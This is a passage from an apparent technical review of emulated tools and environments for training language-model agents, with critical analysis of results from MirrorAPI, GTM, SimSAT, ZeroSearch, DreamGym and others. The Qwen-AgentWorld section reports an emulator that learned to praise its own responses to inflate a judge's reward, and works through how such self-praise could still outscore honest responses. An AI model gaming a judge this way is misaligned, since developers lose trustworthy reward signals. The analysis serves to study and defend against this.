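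A second version, MirrorAPI-Cache, was trained further on 110,700 samples from the StableToolBench cache, apart from 200 that the researchers set aside for testing. It scored 84.9 for similarity on those 200, compared with 27.1 for the original MirrorAPI. The extra training hardly affected its score on unseen APIs, which fell from 6.86 to 6.81. However, the 200 test calls are a random sample from a cache that agents filled while working on the same benchmark, so many probably resemble calls in the training set. The similarity score is good evidence that MirrorAPI-Cache can keep that benchmark running, but weaker evidence that it would handle new tasks on the same tools.

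Guo and colleagues also wrote 158 tasks that used working APIs and ran three agents on them, each with a single-path and a tree-search method. In each run, the agent used the real APIs, MirrorAPI or an emulator based on GPT-4o. Pass rates with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs. Pass rates with GPT-4o were clearly lower, although an emulator that reports success too often might be expected to raise them.

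This is the best evidence that a trained emulator can replace real tools in a benchmark, but it has limits. Similar averages could come from successes on different tasks. The researchers also removed every task with a broken tool, and they drew the tasks from all available APIs, most of which were presumably in MirrorAPI's training data.

### Tools the emulator has never seen

On successful calls to unseen APIs, the judge rated o1-preview higher, but MirrorAPI's responses were closer to the real ones in both BLEU and embedding similarity (69.9 against 65.6). The judge's score reflects plausibility, but similarity matters more for an agent that will later use the real tool. Neither measure shows whether a price or date is right, and the test covers only 38 APIs.

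MirrorAPI scored 89.9 on failed calls, which is surprisingly high for APIs that were not in its training data. The most likely reason is that APIs on the same marketplace share error formats, which it could learn from the 10,000 failed calls it was trained on. A general model can detect that a parameter is missing but cannot predict how RapidAPI would word the error. This advantage may disappear with an API from outside the marketplace, such as an airline's own.

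*GTM* estimated how well its invented tools cover real ones. It compared their descriptions with those of about 39,000 tools from a marketplace for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to tools. Just over 20% overlapped. Most of the real tools outside the overlap were tied to a platform such as Slack or GitHub. The 20% figure may overestimate coverage, because tools with similar descriptions can behave differently.

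### When a language model writes the correct answers

The general GTM emulator is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5 1.5B. Its developers had Qwen2.5 72B judge whether its responses had the right format, contained no contradictions, and fitted the tool call and conversation. The table gives the share of responses that passed every check.

| Model | Single calls | Multi-turn | Invalid calls | Average |
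|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 90.3% | 53.0% | 40.2% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.8% | 85.6% | 64.7% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.8% | 84.0% | 74.6% | 85.8% |
| GTM 1.5B | 95.5% | 86.7% | 86.1% | 89.4% |

That is a large improvement for such a small model. But the judge had no real responses to compare with, so the evaluation measures whether responses are consistent, not whether they are true. GTM's lead over the bigger models comes mainly from handling invalid calls, and its training data included errors made for this purpose. On the other two tests, the prompted 7B model averages 92.2% and GTM 91.1%.

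One specialised version of GTM was fine-tuned on recorded results from a real tool, which compiles and runs CUDA kernels (small programs for graphics processors) and reports whether they work and how fast they are. This version predicted with 90.7% accuracy whether a kernel would compile and with 96.0% accuracy whether it would produce correct results.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the published precision and recall imply that only about 12% of the kernels were correct. A model that always predicted "incorrect" would be right about 88% of the time. GTM rejected 29% of the correct kernels, which is over-rejection again, this time measured against a real tool.

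### Learning how calls change state

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on data that excluded every service in EnvSimBench. They then tested it on that benchmark, which requires the complete new state to match exactly (config match). The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Model | Right state, no change needed (of 100) | Right state, change needed (of 300) | Config match |
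|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before fine-tuning | 51 | 67 | 29.5% |
| Fine-tuned on 5,000 samples | 99 | 41 | 35.0% |
| The same, with reasoning traces | 99 | 22 | 30.3% |
| Fine-tuned only on calls that change state | 96 | 94 | 47.5% |
| Fine-tuned on a balanced mix of 6,230 samples | 99 | 82 | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, prompted | 100 | 69 | 42.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, prompted, reasoning on | 100 | 74 | 43.5% |

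In the main result, the balanced 4B model scored 45.3% and the best general model with reasoning off scored 42.3%. The difference is 12 of 400 samples, or seven if the general model is allowed to reason first. Each score has a margin of error of about five points, so the two models could easily be equally good. Matching a model about 100 times its size would still be useful, because the small model costs much less to run.

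Most of the improvement came from the easier samples. Of the 63 additional states that the balanced model got right, 48 had an empty list of changes as the correct answer. On calls that change the state, its correct answers rose from 67 to 82, while the model trained on 5,000 samples got worse. On calls with seven or more changes, the balanced model got only six of 50 right, compared with 12 for Qwen3.5.

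Training an emulator only on selected kinds of calls can bias it toward reporting success, which config match alone doesn't reveal. The model trained only on calls that change state had the highest config match (although the paper describes the balanced model as the best on that measure), but it never returned the right response text on failed or read-only calls. It tended to return the kind of success message it had seen in training, even when it correctly predicted that nothing had changed.

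Liu and colleagues also tried the balanced 4B model in EnvScaler, a system that generates simulated services and keeps those that pass a quality filter. The filter passed 204 services made with the 4B model, compared with 191 made with EnvScaler's usual large models. They present this as a 6.8% improvement at less than a tenth of the cost, but warn that the evaluation is circular because the filter and the model's training data overlap. The training logs came from 191 EnvScaler services, apparently the same ones that had passed the filter, so the model may simply have learned to produce what the filter accepts.

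### Mixed results from reasoning traces

Adding reasoning traces, which are worked explanations that lead to a response, to the 5,000 EnvSimBench samples lowered config match from 35.0% with responses alone to 30.3%. When the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, the traces raised config match from 31.8% to 33.5%. The researchers suggest that traces add noise when the tool's code is simple, and that consistent gains may require much more data.

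MirrorAPI's training data included 44,440 reasoning traces written by o1-preview. Adding them raised the judge's score on unseen APIs slightly, from 6.70 to 6.86. The score fell to 6.51 when the trained emulator wrote out its reasoning before responding, so it responds directly by default. Training on the traces after the ordinary pairs, instead of mixing the two, gave 6.33. This is lower than the 6.70 for training without traces, although the paper claims it is higher. The test used only 200 calls, so differences this small may be due to chance.

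One possible problem is that o1-preview had already seen the real response when it wrote each trace. If the fare was $189, o1-preview could write that the tool looked up the flight and found that price. This explanation would be true, but the emulator couldn't use it to work out the fare of a different flight. Traces of a tool's code should be more useful, because an emulator that has the code can follow the same steps for a new call.

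### Training against a judge

*Qwen-AgentWorld* trains its emulator in three stages. The first, continued pre-training, exposes the model to recorded environments and to specialist texts on subjects such as law and medicine. Many recorded responses only repeat the call, so predicting them teaches the model little. The developers therefore measure the word overlap between call and response, and train on only 5% of the tokens in responses that are almost pure repetition. The remaining tokens stay in the prompt as context.

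The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on 7,094 trajectories with reasoning. A general model produced three candidates for each prompt, a judge compared them, and the developers kept the best one if its score was high enough. The third stage, reinforcement learning, uses one response from each of 92,308 trajectories. When the developers used several responses from the same trajectory, the samples shared so much text that training quickly collapsed.

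Most of the reward comes from a judge model, which scores five qualities from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Programs check some of the responses and give them 25 points or none. The developers combine the judge's and the programs' rewards in a ratio of 9 to 1. They added the program checks because the emulator had learned to praise its own responses.

If the ratio is a weighted average for each response, the program checks alone can't stop self-praise from raising the reward. Suppose an honest response gets 4 on every quality and passes the program's check. Its reward is $0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 25 = 20.5$. A wrong response that fails the check but gets 5 on every quality from the judge by praising itself has a higher reward, $0.9 \times 25 = 22.5$. Also, only some of the data has a program check.

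The other protections therefore matter more. Content with one right value must match exactly, so praise can't make up for a wrong number. A separate program extracts the predicted response from the emulator's output, so the judge doesn't see any self-praise in the reasoning. If the judge fails to return a valid score, the reward is zero. These measures make gaming harder, but a phrase that influences the judge could still raise the score for parts of a response that have no single right value.

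In another experiment, the developers trained the model with reinforcement learning on terminal data alone. Scores rose by 14.2 points on terminals, 11.8 on web search, 11.5 on software engineering and 5.0 on tool calls. They conclude that the model learned general principles about how environments respond. That may be partly true, but terminal sessions contain few facts that would help predict search results, and the gains appeared within ten training steps. Another explanation is that the model learned the style and level of detail that score well on the rubric in every environment.

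### Which comparisons are like for like

The fairest comparison is between a model's scores on the same test before and after training. The last column shows the best general model each project tested.

| Emulator and measure | Before training | After training | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorAPI, judge's score on unseen APIs (out of 10) | 3.0 | 6.9 | 7.7 (o1-preview) |
| GTM, judged consistency | 61.2% | 89.4% | 85.8% (Qwen2.5 14B) |
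| EnvSimBench's 4B model, config match | 29.5% | 45.3% | 43.5% (Qwen3.5 397B, reasoning on) |
| Qwen-AgentWorld 35B, tool calls (out of 100) | 57.9 | 64.8 | 70.1 (GPT-5.4) |
| Qwen-AgentWorld 397B, tool calls (out of 100) | 68.3 | 68.2 | 70.1 (GPT-5.4) |

Scores in different rows are not comparable because the tests and measures differ. The comparisons in the last column are also weaker than they appear, because the general models tested against GTM were all small and those tested against MirrorAPI are now old.

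MirrorAPI also learned from about 13 request-response pairs per API, while the general models apparently had only the documentation. A developer with those pairs could include several in a general model's prompt, as StableToolBench does. If that closed most of the gap on familiar APIs, it would show that the recorded responses matter more than the training.

Based on the two Qwen-AgentWorld models, training seems to add less when the starting model is stronger, at least for tool calls. The small amount of tool data may be part of the reason. Tool calls made up only 179 of the trajectories in the second training stage and 4,156 (4.5%) in the third, the smallest share of any environment in both stages. More recorded tool calls might still improve the larger model.

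### Speed and cost

GTM took about half as long per call as the Jina search service (0.48 seconds on one graphics processor against 0.92), but it made each step of agent training more than six times as fast (105 seconds against 661). Rate limits probably explain much of the difference, since Jina allowed only 40 requests a minute. Training was 11 times as fast when GTM replaced the CUDA tool, which has to compile and run every program. A tool that responds in a few milliseconds from a local database would be faster than any of these emulators.

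The computation needed for a call grows roughly with the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, about 11 times as many as GTM, and its tool-use prompts in AgentWorldBench average 59,300 tokens. If a short GTM call takes 1,200 tokens, a call to the larger model with a prompt of that average length needs about 560 times as much computation. Reusing the computation for parts of the prompt that don't change would reduce the larger model's computation considerably.

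Training an emulator on real request-response pairs also requires many calls to the real tools. Collecting 200 requests for each of 7,500 APIs takes 1.5 million calls, about as many as 19 agent training runs of 80,000 calls each. This would make little sense for a single run. It is worthwhile when many teams or runs share the emulator, or when the calls for data collection are cheap and safe, unlike the ones the agent would make.

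### What happens when the real tool changes

A trained emulator reproduces its tools as they behaved when its training data was recorded. Suppose an airline raises its booking fee from $12 to $15. An emulator trained on old bookings will probably keep adding $12, while a prompted model that gets its examples from recent recordings can switch to $15 immediately. Even if the schema in the prompt lists the new fee, the trained emulator may not apply it reliably, because it saw the old fee many times in training.

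APIs on public marketplaces change often. Guo and colleagues had to write new tasks for their comparison with the real environment because many of the APIs behind the StableToolBench tasks no longer worked. Such changes may also explain part of the original MirrorAPI's low similarity of 27.1 on the benchmark's cached calls. The cached responses were older than MirrorAPI's training data, so some of the tools could have changed in between. But the cache also contains different APIs and kinds of request, which could explain the low score too. Recording the same calls to the same APIs a year apart would separate the two explanations.

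GTM's invented tools can't go out of date in this way because they never matched a real service. The developer of an emulator trained on real pairs has to repeat some calls regularly, compare the responses and retrain when they diverge. Prices, fees and other facts that change often are better kept in the prompt, where the developer can update them without retraining.

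## Can agents learn real tool use from invented trajectories?

In offline training, an agent can learn from emulated tools without calling them. Language models write complete attempts at tasks, including the user's request, the agent's calls and the tools' responses. Filters remove the attempts that look wrong, and the developer fine-tunes the agent on the rest. Agents trained this way get better at using real tools, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the emulated responses and how much from imitating a stronger model.

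For a trajectory made up of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, fine-tuning adjusts the agent's weights $\phi$ to reduce

$$L(\phi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \log \pi_\phi(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the probability the agent gives to the next token. The mask $m_i$ is usually 1 for the agent's own tokens and 0 for everything else, so the agent reads invented responses only as context. A false response still does harm when it makes a bad action look good. For example, if the agent guesses a payment ID instead of looking it up and the emulator accepts it, the guess stays in the training data with a mask of 1.

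The agent can't exploit the emulator during training because it never calls the emulator. In some pipelines a stronger "teacher" model calls it, and the filter may keep an attempt in which the teacher's wording happened to produce a false success. But this selection happens only once. If a misleading phrase appears in 1% of the teacher's attempts and always works, while other attempts succeed half the time, the phrase will appear in about 2% of the attempts the filter keeps. In reinforcement learning, the phrase's share could keep growing with every update.

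The drawback is that the agent trains only on situations its teacher got into, so it gets no practice recovering from mistakes the teacher wouldn't make.

### Simia-SFT: from 5,000 trajectories to 90,000

Li and colleagues call their offline method Simia-SFT. It has four stages:

1. A language model checks existing "seed" trajectories for completeness, logic and format, and discards the bad ones.
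2. A program builds a prompt from one seed, the tool schemas, the rules of the job and the required format.
3. GPT-5 or o4-mini writes a complete new trajectory in a single pass, playing the customer, the agent and the tools.
4. Ordinary code repairs broken JSON, discards trajectories that use unlisted tools or can't be parsed, and changes the system prompts to match the environment where the agent will work.

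In the third stage, one model writes both the call and the response. An emulator that serves a separate agent has to respond to whatever call the agent makes, but here the model can treat a payment ID as valid simply to fit the story. No later stage checks the meaning of what the model wrote. The language model in the first stage examines only the seeds, and the code in the last stage examines only structure.

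For the airline and retail tasks, Li and colleagues used about 1,500 airline and 3,500 retail trajectories from an existing dataset, APIGen-MT, as seeds to generate 90,000 new ones, 18 per seed. The table gives the average success rate in the two domains on τ²-bench, whose tools run as code.

| Model | Before training | Trained on the 5,000 seeds | Trained on 90,000 emulated trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
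| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7% | 30.4% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 23.8% | 35.7% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.9% | Not reported | 58.9% |

The 32B model scored higher than GPT-4o (54.2%) and almost as high as GPT-4.1 (59.1%), but its success was inconsistent across repeated attempts. It solved 61.7% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but only 38.6% when all three attempts had to succeed.

These are large gains on tools that actually execute, but the seeds came from the same two domains as the test, and Li and colleagues describe them as "in distribution" with τ-bench. The agent had therefore practised on the kinds of tools and rules it would meet in the test. The experiment shows that a model can generate effective training data from a few thousand real trajectories in a familiar domain, but not that an agent can learn an unfamiliar service this way.

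### Emulated and real trajectories in equal numbers

The emulated dataset was 18 times as large as the seed dataset, which could explain its advantage. Li and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on equal numbers of emulated and seed trajectories. The emulated trajectories gave better results than the seed trajectories on τ²-bench, and similar results on OfficeBench and on AgentBench, a set of operating-system, shopping and web-browsing tasks.

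This comparison controls for quantity, but the two datasets differ in more than their tool responses. GPT-5 or o4-mini also wrote the agent's reasoning and actions in the emulated trajectories, while the seeds came from another pipeline. Every prompt contained a seed, so the emulated data was partly based on real responses.

Whether emulated data can match real data seems to depend heavily on which model writes it. In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5 7B scored 30.0% on airline tasks and 40.2% on retail tasks after training on 15,000 trajectories from GPT-5, but 20.0% and 28.7% after training on the same number from o4-mini. The 5,000 real seed trajectories had produced better scores than o4-mini's 15,000 in both domains, at 22.0% and 38.7%.

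The OfficeBench results need more caution. Li and colleagues expanded just 76 seeds, all for tasks in one application, into 30,000 trajectories for tasks across several. In their prompt, they warn against working on files without first checking the directory, which they call a root cause of errors and which somebody presumably discovered by running the real software.

Li and colleagues report that training raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 2.0% to 44.0%. The untrained model did so badly because its reasoning became extremely long and repetitive. In *Simulate to Generalize*, the same untrained model scored 63.2% on two-application tasks and 32.7% on three-application tasks, higher than the 58.8% and 29.1% that Li and colleagues report after training. The apparent gain for this model therefore probably came from fixing something that had gone wrong in the test. The rise in Qwen2.5 7B's score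 from 19.2% to 42.6% is better evidence.

### SynthTools and the missing comparison

*SynthTools* used emulated trajectories for midtraining, a stage between general pre-training and fine-tuning for particular tasks. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acted as the agent in emulated environments. The researchers then trained three Qwen3 base models on its trajectories and tested them on three benchmarks: ACEBench, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and API-Bank, which has working versions of 73 common APIs.

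| Benchmark | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACEBench, normal tasks | 30.7 → 39.7 | 37.7 → 46.6 | 58.3 → 65.1 |
| BFCL, non-live | 29.7 → 33.3 | 62.8 → 65.5 | 69.0 → 70.1 |
| BFCL, live | 9.8 → 20.5 | 39.3 → 40.9 | 43.2 → 53.8 |
| API-Bank, level 1 | 59.1 → 66.4 | 61.1 → 68.6 | 76.1 → 81.3 |

All twelve scores rose, by 1 to 11 percentage points. The pipeline invented the training tools from a list of fields such as finance and healthcare, without seeds from the test domains. In that respect, the result is better evidence of transfer than Simia's.

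But the only baseline is the base model without midtraining. A base model has learned to continue general text, so almost any good examples of tool use might help it, whether or not the tool responses are realistic. The midtrained model could have learned to write well-formed calls, or picked up some of GPT-OSS-120B's habits of reasoning. Isolating the effect of emulation would require training a second copy on the same number of tokens, from trajectories generated by the same agent model using tools that actually run. A third copy, trained on trajectories with the responses blanked out, would show whether the responses matter.

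*SynthTools* also describes its training as ordinary next-token prediction over the trajectories, apparently with no tokens excluded from the loss. If so, the models learned to write the emulator's responses as well as the agent's calls. That may teach them something about how tools behave, but it could also make them more likely to invent a response instead of waiting for the tool.

### Apple's environment-free method

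In July 2026, Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues at Apple described a method that needs only API specifications (*Environment-free Synthetic Data Generation for API-Calling Agents*). In September, the same team's *Simulate to Generalize* generated the specifications too, starting with the names of twelve domains. The team calls the whole pipeline SimSAT.

SimSAT separates the roles of teacher and emulator, which Simia-SFT combines. GLM-5.1, a large open model, fills both roles, but in separate conversations, so the emulator has to respond to calls it didn't write. The emulator's prompt contains the specification, the earlier calls to the same application, the user's task, the current date, and the name and contact details of a fictional user.

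In one published trajectory, the user wants every item over $20 removed from a food-delivery cart. The emulator invents a cart with five kinds of dish, two of them over $20. The teacher removes those two, and the emulator returns a new total after each removal. When the teacher lists the cart again, the two dishes are gone. Each total equals the price of the remaining food plus a $3.99 fee and 8.5% tax on the food.

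Knowing the task helps the emulator produce a cart that makes the task possible, and the emulator's instructions also require some irrelevant items. A real cart might contain nothing over $20, or a dish that costs $22 before a discount and $19 after. An emulator that knows the goal will probably produce such cases less often than real services do, so the agent gets less practice with them.

The team fine-tuned seven Qwen models on 13,506 of these trajectories, which covered 1,062 APIs in 65 fictional applications. They then tested the models on OfficeBench and AppWorld. AppWorld has 457 working APIs in nine everyday applications, and its average task takes 45 calls. Neither benchmark includes any of the training applications. The table shows the share of tasks that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model completed.

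| Training data | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | OfficeBench, two applications | OfficeBench, three applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 15.4% | 68.6% | 46.4% |
| SimSAT | 74.5% | 65.4% | 79.2% | 60.0% |
| With an emulator that ignores earlier calls | 58.7% | 45.1% | 71.8% | 50.4% |
| With a weaker teacher, GLM-4.7 | 68.2% | 54.2% | 77.7% | 59.1% |
| Without the teacher's reasoning | 56.1% | 44.9% | 65.2% | 42.3% |

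This is the strongest evidence in this section that offline training on emulated tools transfers. The benchmarks execute every call, the applications are new to the models, and the gain of about 50 points on AppWorld is too large to be noise. All seven models improved on both benchmarks.

The other rows show that an emulator with no memory of earlier calls still produced 34 of the 49 points gained on normal AppWorld tasks, but less than a third of the gain on OfficeBench. One possible reason for the difference is that AppWorld requires the agent to write Python code, which it can learn from the teacher even if the emulator's responses are inconsistent.

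Removing the teacher's reasoning hurt performance as much as removing the emulator's memory, and on OfficeBench the model did worse than before training. Much of what the agent learns is therefore how a stronger model thinks through a task. But the teacher would have had nothing to act on without the emulator. The experiment didn't run the same teacher on working applications, so it doesn't show how much better real responses would have been.

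The team also trained the models on five older synthetic datasets. Training on Simia's data lowered the 9B model's score on normal AppWorld tasks from 25.2% to 1.6%. *Simulate to Generalize* suggests that Simia's data covers too few applications, since its released trajectories use the OfficeBench APIs. The output format may matter just as much. SimSAT includes 6,265 trajectories in the Python format that AppWorld requires, and a model trained only on another format could fail even if it had learned to use tools. The comparison with the memoryless emulator is fairer because the two pipelines were otherwise identical.

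A further experiment supports the case for variety. With the number of trajectories fixed at 3,524, the 9B model's combined score on the two benchmarks rose from 62.5% when the trajectories covered three domains to 67.7% when they covered all twelve. Each trajectory cost about $0.54 to generate and filter, so the full dataset cost roughly $7,000 to $12,000, depending on whether that figure includes discarded attempts.

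### What filtering can catch

SimSAT discards most of what it generates:

- Its models wrote 82,352 candidate tasks, and a judge accepted 25,729.
- The teacher completed 18,682 of these.
- A final judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, voted three times on each completed trajectory, and 13,506 won a majority.

These filters are good at finding broken formats, impossible tasks and responses that contradict each other. They also change the mix of tasks, because harder tasks fail more often and a filter that keeps only successes removes more of them. Tasks with one application made up 57% of the accepted tasks but 74% of the final trajectories, while the share with three applications fell from 14% to 6%.

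People checked 100 trajectories that the final judge had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. They disagreed with eight acceptances and two rejections, so they agreed with the judge 95% of the time. If the sample is representative, a person would have rejected about 8% of the training set (some 1,100 trajectories). Applying both error rates to all the accepted and rejected trajectories suggests that the judge removed about 82% of the bad ones, which is useful but less impressive than the 95% agreement rate implies.

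The human reviewers used the same criteria as the judge and read the same emulated responses, so they could find a wrong calculation or an unfinished task, but not a mistake about how the real service works. Suppose an airline refunds a cancelled ticket only after a separate call to `request_refund`. The emulator returns "Cancelled. Refund: $160" as soon as the teacher cancels, and later shows a balance that is $160 higher. The teacher tells the customer that the money is on its way. The responses are correctly formatted and consistent, and the task looks complete. An agent trained on this trajectory learns to stop after the cancellation, so real customers don't get their refunds.

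Consistency checks can even preserve such a mistake. SimSAT checks the meaning of responses only for calls that read data. For calls that change data, it checks only the format. The false refund therefore enters the history, and the checker compares later responses with it. If the emulator then returned the balance that the real airline would show, the checker might reject that balance as a contradiction.

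This limit applies to any filter that has no access to the real tool. Let $g(\tau)$ be the probability that the pipeline writes trajectory $\tau$, and $\alpha(\tau)$ the probability that the filters accept it. The training set is then a sample from

$$q(\tau) = \frac{g(\tau)\,\alpha(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} g(\tau')\,\alpha(\tau')}.$$

The real tool $T$ does not appear in this formula, so if two airlines have the same documentation, the pipeline produces the same data for both, even if only one refunds automatically. The models may have learned something about real airlines in pre-training, which makes the data more likely to reflect common rules correctly. That won't help with a company's internal software or with a rule that changed last month.

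More votes from the same judge don't solve this either. If a judge makes a random mistake 10% of the time, a majority of three independent votes is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But a judge that treats refunds as automatic will make the same mistake in all three votes.

The damage is limited if the agent learns to read responses instead of memorising rules. When it uses the real airline's tools, the response to its cancellation may show that no refund has been issued, and a careful agent will then look for another tool. Training on many fictional services should encourage the habit of reading responses, because a rule that holds in one service may not hold in the next. SimSAT's results on AppWorld suggest that agents cope with unfamiliar services on average. Mistakes that most emulated services share are more worrying, because the agent will rarely see anything in training that contradicts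 them.

### How developers combine emulated and real tools

The developers of Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters, used both real and simulated environments. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), they collected more than 3,000 real tool specifications from public code repositories and had language models invent over 20,000 more. They gave different combinations of these tools to thousands of agents and paired each task with a rubric of success criteria. A language model played the user, while a tool emulator updated its state after every call and randomly made some calls fail or only partly succeed. A judge kept the trajectories that met the rubric.

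Adding failures before filtering helps produce examples of recovery, because a trajectory passes if a call fails and the agent finds another way to finish the task. But some tasks can't be finished after a failure, and the agent should then stop and tell the user. The filter keeps those examples only if its rubric counts an honest report as success.

The report acknowledges that emulation has limited fidelity. For coding and software engineering, where the developers considered authenticity crucial, the model's code ran in real sandboxes, and test suites checked whether it worked. This division makes sense because code sandboxes are fairly cheap and their tests give clear results, while thousands of business services have no comparable test. The report credits the synthetic data with significant improvements in tool use, but it doesn't separate the effects of the emulated tools from those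 of the sandboxes.

Other projects combine real and emulated tools in different ways. *MUA-RL* (2025) prepared its agent for reinforcement learning with two sets of trajectories, one from emulated tools and one from real MCP servers. *K2-Horizon* tested public MCP servers with realistic inputs and kept the tools that returned real data. It then emulated those tools in its rollouts because the live servers limited requests and were unstable at scale. The testing at least ensures that the schemas describe tools that exist and work.

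*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), which describes a small open model, combined live MCP services, emulated tools and environments built by an agent. The agent collected real data from the internet, stored it in a local database and wrote each tool as a Python function. These environments have real facts and consistent state, but the agent wrote the functions from documentation. If an airline's documentation doesn't mention that refunds need a separate call, the Python version can get this wrong as easily as an emulator. Coding sandboxes don't help here, because they provide no information about the airline's refund rules. To find such an error, a developer would have to cancel a ticket on the real service, or on a test account that behaves like it, and compare the results.

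## Does reinforcement learning inside an emulated environment carry over to real tools?

Agents trained with reinforcement learning in an emulated environment usually do better on real tools afterwards. Four projects also trained an agent in the real environment for comparison, and on average the emulated runs scored between about six points worse and six points better than the real ones. Where the emulated runs scored better, the developers had usually also changed the feedback, the tasks or the difficulty, so it is hard to attribute the advantage to emulation itself.

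### Practice that nobody has checked

Developers can filter a whole dataset of fixed trajectories before training starts, but not in online training, where the agent produces each batch of attempts only after the previous update. In *EnvACE*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained for 470 steps with 64 attempts per step, or about 30,000 attempts of up to 30 turns each.

The agent's behaviour also changes during training. Suppose a developer confirms before training that an emulator handles flight searches and simple bookings well. A thousand updates later, the agent might split a payment between two cards or change a booking after check-in, and the earlier accuracy figure is weak evidence that the emulator handles such calls correctly.

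Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, give a condition under which improvement in the emulator guarantees improvement in the real environment. Write $\pi$ for the agent before an update, $\pi'$ for the agent after it, and $J$ for expected reward. If emulated and real reward differ by at most $\Delta$ for both agents, then

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi') - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{emulated}}(\pi') - J_{\text{emulated}}(\pi) - 2\Delta.$$

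The error $\Delta$ counts twice because the emulated success rate may be too low for the old agent and too high for the new one. For a single reward at the end of a task, the simulation lemma limits $\Delta$ to $1-(1-e)^H$, where $e$ is the largest error on any call and $H$ is the number of calls. With a 1% error and ten calls, the emulated success rate has to rise by more than 19 points to guarantee a real improvement.

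Chen and colleagues conclude that an emulator needs accurate rewards and consistent transitions but doesn't have to copy the environment exactly. Their theorem supports this only in part. It allows the emulator to use a simplified description of each page, but if the real environment is deterministic, the transition error is the probability of predicting the wrong next state within that description. They state that this error can be very small in practice, but their quality check doesn't measure it. They had GPT-4o rate the responses from 0 to 2 on qualities such as consistency and informativeness. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether training carries over.

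### A search engine that gets worse on purpose

In ZeroSearch, Sun and colleagues trained agents to answer questions by searching the web. The emulator was a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on real queries and search results. Its prompt contained the question, the correct answer and an instruction to write either "useful" documents or "noisy" ones, which don't contain enough information to answer the query.

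The share of noisy documents grows during training. At step $i$ of $m$, the probability of a noisy result is

$$p_i = p_s + \frac{b^{i/m}-1}{b-1}\,(p_e - p_s),$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the probabilities at the start and the end, and $b$ is 4 by default. If the probability rises from 0 to 50%, it is only about 17% halfway through and 30% after three quarters of the run. The agent therefore learns how to search while the results are still good.

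The reward is the F1 score, which measures how closely the words of the agent's answer match those of the correct one, so no model judges the answers. If the correct answer is "Boston", that word alone scores 1, while a ten-word sentence containing it scores 0.18. The researchers chose F1 because an earlier measure had led the agent to write very long answers, which were more likely to include the correct one.

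The control agent was trained with the same algorithm on real Google results, and all agents used Google in the test. The table shows average accuracy across seven question sets for agents based on Qwen2.5 3B.

| Search engine during training | Accuracy on Google |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 8.8% |
| Prompted emulator, 3B / 7B / 14B | 29.4% / 31.4% / 31.5% |
| Fine-tuned emulator, 3B / 7B / 14B | 30.5% / 33.5% / 34.5% |
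| Fine-tuned 14B, noise fixed at 50% | 32.6% |
| Google | 32.8% |

These results are good evidence that search skills carry over. Even training with the weakest emulator produced about 80% of the gain from training with the best one. Some of that gain doesn't come from learning to search, though, since a version of the 3B model trained to reason without any search tool reached 18.5%.

The claim that emulation beats Google is less certain. The 14B emulator won all six comparisons (three models, each in two versions), but by only 0.5 to 3.6 points. The scores are consistent with 500 questions in six of the test sets and 72 in the seventh, where a single question changes the overall average by 0.2 points. Switching the training algorithm from REINFORCE to PPO lowered the score by 1.8 points, about as much as the 1.7-point lead over Google in the table.

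With the noise fixed at 50%, the lead over Google disappeared for Qwen and shrank from 1.9 to 0.6 points for Llama 3.2 3B. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the gradual increase in difficulty. A developer could do something similar with Google by mixing irrelevant pages into its results, but Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

### DreamGym's web pages and household tasks

DreamGym, a system by Chen and colleagues, emulates a shopping site (WebShop), a text version of household tasks (ALFWorld) and a set of realistic websites (WebArena). Agents in these environments use clicks and typed commands more than structured tool calls, but the training problem is the same.

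The emulator, called the experience model, is a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It takes the task, the history and the agent's action, reasons about what should happen, and generates the next page and the reward. It describes pages as short lists of their elements, because raw web code would add length without teaching the agent much.

The replay buffer stores past interactions. Before each prediction, the program retrieves those most similar to the current one and adds them to the experience model's prompt. The buffer starts with recordings from the real environment, and the program adds new emulated interactions during training. These additions keep the examples relevant to what the agent is doing, but a mistake in an emulated interaction can later be retrieved as an example.

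The task curriculum generates variations of tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If $k$ of $n$ attempts succeed, the program values the task at

$$V = \frac{k}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right).$$

For eight attempts, this is 0.25 if four succeed, 0.19 if two succeed, and zero if all succeed or all fail, in which case the task would give GRPO no training signal anyway.

The control agents trained on 80,000 steps in the real environments. Another group trained first in DreamGym and then on 5,000 real steps. The table shows the published success rates averaged over three models and two algorithms, GRPO and PPO.

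| Benchmark | Real environment | DreamGym only | DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.2% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| ALFWorld | 69.5% | 63.9% | 70.9% |
| WebArena | 6.4% | 11.8% | 12.2% |

Chen and colleagues describe the DreamGym agents as on par with the controls in WebShop and ALFWorld. That is fair for WebShop but generous for ALFWorld, where the DreamGym agents scored 2 to 9 points lower in all six comparisons. The mixed approach looks better, scoring higher than real training in nine of the twelve comparisons on these two benchmarks.

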